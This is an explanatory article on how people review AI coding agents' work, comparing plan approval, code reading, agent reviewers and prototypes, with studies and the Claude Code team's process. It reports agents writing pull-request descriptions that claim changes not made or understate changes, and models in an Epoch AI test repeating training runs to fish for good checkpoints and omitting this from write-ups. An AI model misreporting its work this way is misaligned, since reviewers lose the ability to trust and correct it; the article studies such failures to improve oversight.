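The researchers counted any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406, or 1.7 percent. When they checked the method against 600 requests labeled by hand, it missed 45 percent of the mismatches, and 26 percent of those it flagged were false alarms. At those error rates, the true share would be about 2.4 percent. Even that is probably too low, because the score reflects only a description's rough outline. If an agent wrote that the panel handled withdrawn claims, the description would score well as long as the agent had changed the right kinds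 of file, even if the panel didn't handle those claims.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or badly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45 percent, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22 percent, it understated what it had done, and 19 percent contained generic or unfinished text. A reviewer who looks for a falsely claimed change will find that it is missing. Understated descriptions may be the most dangerous for a reviewer who reads only the summary, because they give no hint of the extra changes.

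Developers accepted only 28 percent of the mismatched requests, compared with 80 percent of the others. Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests. Developers accepted just eight of those. For the other four agents combined, they accepted about 62 percent of the mismatched requests and 82 percent of the others. Some of the Copilot requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The mismatched requests also received fewer comments than the rest, which fits abandoned work better than reviewers noticing false descriptions and rejecting them.

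The mismatched requests that developers did accept took an average of 56 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for the others. The researchers describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, though most of that time was presumably spent waiting rather than working.

A description can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models struggled and then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented the models'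 methods in detail, although those methods contributed little.

Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. Their task was much harder than an ordinary software change, and there is more bad news to leave out when a model can't reach a target than when it has fixed a bug. But Gong and colleagues' score would not detect this kind of omission, and neither would a reviewer who compared each sentence of a walkthrough with the code.

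### Evidence that a reviewer can rerun

An agent might support the same statement about the insurance website in several ways. It could write in the walkthrough that customers can't see one another's insurance claims, which the reviewer must take on trust. It could attach the output of a test, which is more specific, but the reviewer still relies on the agent to report it accurately. Or it could add the test to the project with the command that runs it, so the reviewer can run it on the submitted code and see the result without trusting the agent's report.

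Rerunning a test shows whether the agent reported the result accurately, but not whether the test was a good one. Shafique and colleagues' version of `less` passed nearly all of its tests while ignoring several of its options. The reviewer still has to read the test to see what it checks. It also helps to rerun the test without the agent's change, because a test that passes either way doesn't show that the change did anything.

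A reviewer may be unable to rerun an agent's test later, because the test may depend on an account, service or setting that existed only on the agent's machine. Cognition has Devin propose saving the setup steps that worked as a file in the project, mainly to speed up later sessions. A reviewer could use the same file to repeat the test. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that work with both images and code, calls for a fuller log. For each step, the agent would record what it saw, which code it changed, which check it expected to improve and the result of rerunning that check. This would help a reviewer find where an agent misread a screenshot, though few people would read such a log from start to finish.

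A reviewer can watch a short video in a minute, while starting an unfamiliar application to test it may take half an hour. Companies sell recordings partly as a way to avoid that delay. Some tools make testing quicker. Nelle and Robbins describe how a reviewer can take over the remote desktop where Cursor's agent has the modified application running. After watching a successful login, for example, the reviewer can type a wrong password and see what happens.

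## Can approving the plan replace reviewing the code?

A plan seldom reveals coding errors, so something else has to catch them. People disagree about whether that should be tests, human reviewers or other agents, and some doubt that the plan is worth approving at all. Few hold any of these views without qualification, and many of the most vocal advocates sell a tool that fits their view.

### Approve the plan and let tests check the code

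The first argument for approving the plan instead of reviewing the code is that agents write more code than people can read. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganizing software development around agents, argues that reading each line made sense when a person had written it but "can't keep up once agents write most of the diff". Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Inspecting that much code at the reading speeds Fagan gave would take 19 to 133 hours a week, while reading an average plan takes a few minutes.

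Kiro recommends that developers hand over code review gradually. They first read the agent's code line by line to learn where it fails, then let an AI reviewer handle the early rounds of review while they focus on design, architecture and effects on neighboring systems. This advice suits Kiro's own product, which uses staged documents.

Some teams have gone further. Willison describes one at the software company StrongDM that started in July 2025 with the rule "no hand-coded software" and soon had to work out how anyone would know that the code worked. Much depends on the tests. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds:

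- An end-to-end test runs the whole application as a user would.
- A property test checks a general rule against many generated inputs, such as the rule that no customer ever sees another customer's claim.
- A differential test gives two versions of a program the same input and compares the results.

A property test of that rule could catch the mixed-up customer data in the insurance company's claims panel, an error that a reviewer wouldn't see by reading a sound plan. Somebody has to think of the rule first, but a person reviewing the plan's list of tests can do that without reading any code.

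Dex Horthy, one of the best-known critics of unread code, also advocates planning. He runs HumanLayer, which sells a coding tool built around planning with people in the loop. In July 2025 his company let agents write code that nobody read. According to AI Engineer, the agents eventually hit a problem they couldn't solve, and Horthy had to investigate a codebase he had stopped following. He brought code review back. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* reports that HumanLayer also put more effort into planning and program design.

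Horthy worries most about design. A test can show that a patch fixes a bug, but not that the patch has made two parts of the system depend on each other, so that a change to one will break the other months later. According to PostHog's summary in *Can software factories actually work?*, he has since argued that no improvement to the software around the model will make unread code work at scale.

A plan can show a link between two parts of a system if the agent intends that link from the start. Approving the plan doesn't help with links the agent adds while coding, which is when many of the important ambiguities appeared in Shafique and colleagues' Linux programs.

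Anthropic suggests four ways for a team to measure whether plan mode is working:

| Measure | What else could improve it |
|---|---|
| Share of changes that merge from the first implementation | Reviewers who stop reading closely |
| Time from plan approval to merge | The same, or smaller changes |
| Rounds of rework per change | The same |
| How often the merged diff matches the saved plan | Editing the plan to fit the code |

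A team whose reviewers approved everything without reading it would do very well on the first three. The fourth has a different problem. Anthropic also tells engineers to update the plan whenever the implementation departs from it, and suggests a script to enforce this, so the final diff will match the final plan almost by definition. Comparing the diff with the version of the plan that the person approved would be more informative.

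A better measure, from the playbook's chapter on code review, is the ratio of defects a team catches before merging to defects that reach users. A team could compare that ratio for changes with and without an approved plan, as long as the two groups were similar in difficulty.

Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on the plan and tests alone, either. In its process, an AI reviewer compares each diff with the saved plan, and a person responsible for that part of the code must still approve the change. Anthropic warns that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the total.

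### Keep reading the code

People who want to keep code review argue that, unlike plan approval, it finds faults in code whose plan was sound and keeps developers familiar enough with the system to repair it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed fewer than half of the hidden defects, but plan approval and the supplied checks might have caught none of them.

The evidence on familiarity comes mainly from Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. The researchers assigned each student at random to one of two AI tools, both running GPT-4.1:

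- **Agent:** it edited the student's files directly, showed each change as a diff to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done.
- **Chatbot:** it couldn't see the student's code and gave only short, generic snippets, so the student had to write the program.

Students had up to 50 minutes. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add colored symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone used the chatbot for this task, so nobody could have an agent write the code.

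The agent group built a more complete game in less time but scored much lower on the questions (*p* < 0.002). The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, so the average chatbot user understood their code better than roughly four in five agent users. The agent group's advantage largely disappeared on the final task because its members started from better code but understood it less. After adjusting for how complete the first version was, the researchers found that agent users did worse at extending it.

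Understanding also varied with how students handled the agent's changes:

| How students handled a change | Students who did so | Average score on the questions | Average score on an earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted it automatically | 6 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Rejected it or edited it by hand | 15 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
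| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Some students appear in several rows. The seven who reviewed the agent's changes file by file understood the most, though they were also more skilled to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The experiment compares writing code with supervising an agent, and it suggests that reading an agent's changes doesn't fully replace writing them. It is stronger evidence that agents reduce understanding than that code review restores it.

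Agent users did about as well as the others when asked how the game would behave if a piece of code changed. The questions may have been too easy, or people may keep a fair idea of what their software does while losing track of how it does it. If the second explanation is right, they could still judge a plan that describes the software's behavior.

The students were also building a toy project, and only 16 percent of them expected to need to modify it later. Agent users also spent less time on the code, which may explain part of the gap. Balepur and colleagues did not test plan mode, but they suggest it might help.

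Two smaller studies also suggest that people lose understanding when they only watch, though neither is about code review itself. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 developers working on existing code. An agent cut the average time by 61.7 percent compared with an assistant that only answered questions, but the code was not significantly more correct, and developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. In the other study, Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Among those using AI, the ones who learned most had also asked it follow-up questions or requested explanations.

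One objection to reviewing all the code is that there is too much of it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of agent users agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace. The number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. A team that reads everything must either merge less or read faster and notice less. Merging less is a good option for software that people must maintain for years, but it gives up much of the speed that agents offer.

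### Let agents review, and save people for selected changes

Monperrus (2026), an academic at KTH in Stockholm, makes the strongest version of this argument in *The End of Code Review*, which presents no new data. He argues that agents can now do everything code review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through a team. He considers having agents write code and people review it a dead end, because reviewers are prone to approve plausible code without checking it properly, and the review queue grows as agents produce more code. He proposes that a second agent review most changes and that people decide only on high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

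Monperrus's evidence against human review weakens his case for agent review. To show that human review adds little, he cites research at Microsoft which concluded that it rarely catches deep logical errors. To show that agents are good enough, he cites studies in which their comments were about as good as a trained human reviewer's. But if human reviewers miss the deep errors, agents that match them may miss them too. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", although Liu and colleagues found that language models often give different results on repeated runs. His point about volume doesn't depend on either claim.

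The Claude Code team at Anthropic already works much like this. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes the path of a typical change:

1. Claude runs the tests and other automatic checks, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the conversation that produced it.
2. After the pull request opens, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and those that survive go to the author in order of severity.
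3. A separate security review follows. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
5. Anthropic's own staff use the new version first, and customers receive it gradually, so the team can switch off or undo a change that misbehaves.

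From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted (undid after merging) fell by more than 40 percent. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without a rise in reverts or incidents.

These are good results, but a lower share of reverted changes doesn't necessarily mean that fewer bad changes reached users. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50. If it then merged 2,000 and the share reverted fell by 40 percent, from 5 to 3 percent, it would have reverted 60, so users could have met slightly more bad changes than before. Without a comparison group, we also can't rule out that the share fell because the models improved over the summer, changes got smaller, or the team repaired faulty changes instead of reverting them. The headline figures also leave out incidents,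 which the team considers as important a warning sign as reverts.

Anthropic sells both the agent that writes this code and a service that reviews code, so it benefits if readers conclude that Claude can review code written by Claude. But the team also depends on its own process, since Anthropic would lose customers if it released a bad version of Claude Code.

The team's diagram of a change has no stage for approving a plan, although Anthropic tells customers in its playbook to build nothing without one. Planning may happen before the first stage in the diagram. But if people no longer read most of the code, the plan is one of the few places left where they could correct what the agent is trying to do.

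The best objection to the process is that every AI reviewer the team describes is Claude, so the reviewers may share blind spots. A developer who blogs as paddo raised it in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of five reviewers misses 30 percent of bugs. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same bug about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵). But if 20 percent of bugs are of a kind the model never notices, at least 20 percent will get through however many copies review the code.

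His own logs cover 51 cases in which a different company's model reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it. The second model found at least one serious bug in 29 of them. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

paddo admits that the numbers are rough. One large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. There is a further problem, because he didn't have Claude review the same changes a second time. A fresh review by the same model might have found some of those bugs too. His benchmark is more persuasive on this point. One Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a change, and a Gemini model passed them every time.

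This objection is easy to meet by using different models as reviewers, as Monperrus already recommends. The loss of human understanding is harder to fix. The Claude Code team acknowledges that review also builds shared knowledge of the code, but it claims that nobody now keeps a complete picture of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That was probably true of most large codebases before agents, but somebody used to understand each part.

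### Drop the plan for most work

Ayman Nadeem believed in planning and built Nuanced, a desktop application in which a developer discussed a feature with an agent, settled the ambiguities and approved a lasting specification before the agent wrote any code. The product failed, and Nadeem explains why in *Plan mode is dead* (2026).

Nadeem thinks plan modes had two purposes, to give the agent precise instructions and to help people understand what they were building. Precise instructions matter less as models get better at exploring a codebase and making reasonable assumptions, because models can then reliably make more decisions without asking a person. Helping people understand what they are building matters more than ever, but Nadeem thinks a plan is the wrong tool for it.

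Users of Nuanced were reluctant to read its long specifications, and Nadeem found AI-generated text painful to read. The company added a guided tour of the important parts, but this put more text on the screen and raised the question of why the full document existed. Nuanced also made users finish thinking before they could start building, even though people usually understand part of a problem, try something and change their minds when they see the result.

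Nadeem is arguing against his own former commercial interest, which makes him more credible than most people in this dispute. Some of the evidence also supports him. In the Waypoint study, agents passed every test of the ticket's requirements even without a plan. Code is also so easy to discard that people can use a rough first version, instead of a plan, to check whether the agent is building the right thing.

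But one failed product is weak evidence about plan modes in general. Nuanced's documents may have been much longer than an ordinary plan, and people often skip documents that would have helped them. Claude Code's users still reject many of the plans they see, so they evidently find things to change. A better model would also still have to ask about constraints that aren't written down anywhere it can look, such as those Felder and colleagues heard about.

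Nadeem could answer that the agent should ask about those things directly when they come up, not bury them in a document. That seems right for many decisions, but the agent can only ask about an assumption if it recognizes that it has made one. A plan at least gives a person a chance to notice assumptions that the agent didn't.

### When the person in charge can't read code

Some people don't have a choice between reading the plan and reading the code. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice's software platform, which handles tasks including scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Coding agents built it under the direction of one operator with no formal training in software engineering. The researchers interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and checked her account against six months of project records.

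She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it started work. A separate agent reviewed the finished code, and she then tried the feature herself in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval. For hard decisions, she put the same question to Claude, Gemini and GPT models separately and compared their answers. The coding agents had no access to live data. She decided which lessons they could save for later sessions.

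So she kept control at the points where an agent's work would become permanent or start to affect people. Approving the approach was one of several such points, and the one where she had the least information, since she couldn't check whether the agent was right about code she couldn't read. Staging worked better for anything visible, because she could see whether a page did what she wanted.

Most of the trouble came from parts she couldn't see. She couldn't tell whether a backup would work, so she relied on automatic monitors, several of which checked only that the backup steps had happened. One audit stopped running without alerting anyone. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. For example, if 20 of 100 checks never ran and 78 of the other 80 passed, the report would show 97.5 percent. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running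 job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

After these failures, the operator stopped trusting a test just because it passed. She had faults put back into the software to see whether the test would fail. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's accumulated checks with four published security standards that nobody had consulted when writing the checks, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This shows that the operator and the agents had thought of most of the standard dangers, but it doesn't show that every check worked.

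The study can't show how well her process caught errors, because it doesn't count the bugs her reviewing agents found or missed and covers only one project with one operator and no comparison. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. The study does show that a person who can't review code can still set up useful controls, and that approving plans was only a small part of what she had to do.

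### Three changes, four predictions

Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", or how much damage a mistake could do. This explains some of the disagreement, because people who work on different kinds of software often give advice about different changes. The table shows what each position implies for three changes.

| Position | Small, reversible fix | Large feature | Database migration |
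|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan, test the code | A one-line plan is enough, and tests catch the rest | Approval prevents the costliest mistakes, and most code merges the first time | Approval catches a wrong rule, and a trial run catches a wrong script |
| Keep reading the code | A person reads the short diff in a minute or two | Without reading, faults slip through and later changes get harder | A person must read every line |
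| Let agents review | No person is needed | Agents find the bugs, and one person judges whether the feature is right | Agents review first, but people must approve |
| Drop the plan | The agent makes the fix and the person looks at the result | An early version teaches people more than a plan | The position is weakest here, because trying something out assumes you can undo it |

For a small fix, the positions hardly differ in the effort they require. Writing and reading a full plan would often take longer than redoing the work, and tests or an agent's review should catch most faults. A team can find out with little effort whether those checks are enough by having someone read a random sample of the merged fixes.

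Their main disagreement is about the large feature, and they make different predictions that a team could measure. If plan approval is enough, features with approved plans should need less rework without causing more failures for users, even when nobody reads the code. If reading matters for maintenance, teams that stop reading should be slower to repair and extend those features six months later. The Claude Code team's figures cover about four months and measure reverts, so they can't settle this. If Nadeem is right, developers who start from a quick prototype should end up with a feature closer to what they wanted than developers who spend the same amount of time but start from a plan.

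A database migration changes the structure or contents of stored data. Suppose the insurance company wants to merge the statuses "withdrawn" and "closed" into one. Once the script has overwritten the old values, the company can't tell which customers withdrew their claims unless it has a backup. Reading the plan helps here because a manager who can't read code may know that the legal department needs the distinction. But a sound plan doesn't protect the data from a faulty script, so an engineer should also read the script, which is usually short.

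Anthropic suggests a program that blocks the agent from editing migrations without an approved change ticket. This makes someone decide whether to approve the change, but doesn't tell them whether the migration is safe. The healthcare operator discovered that a monitor reporting that last night's backup succeeded doesn't tell them either. Before approving, the engineer could restore the backup to a separate copy of the database and run the migration there, which would test both the script and the ability to restore from the backup.
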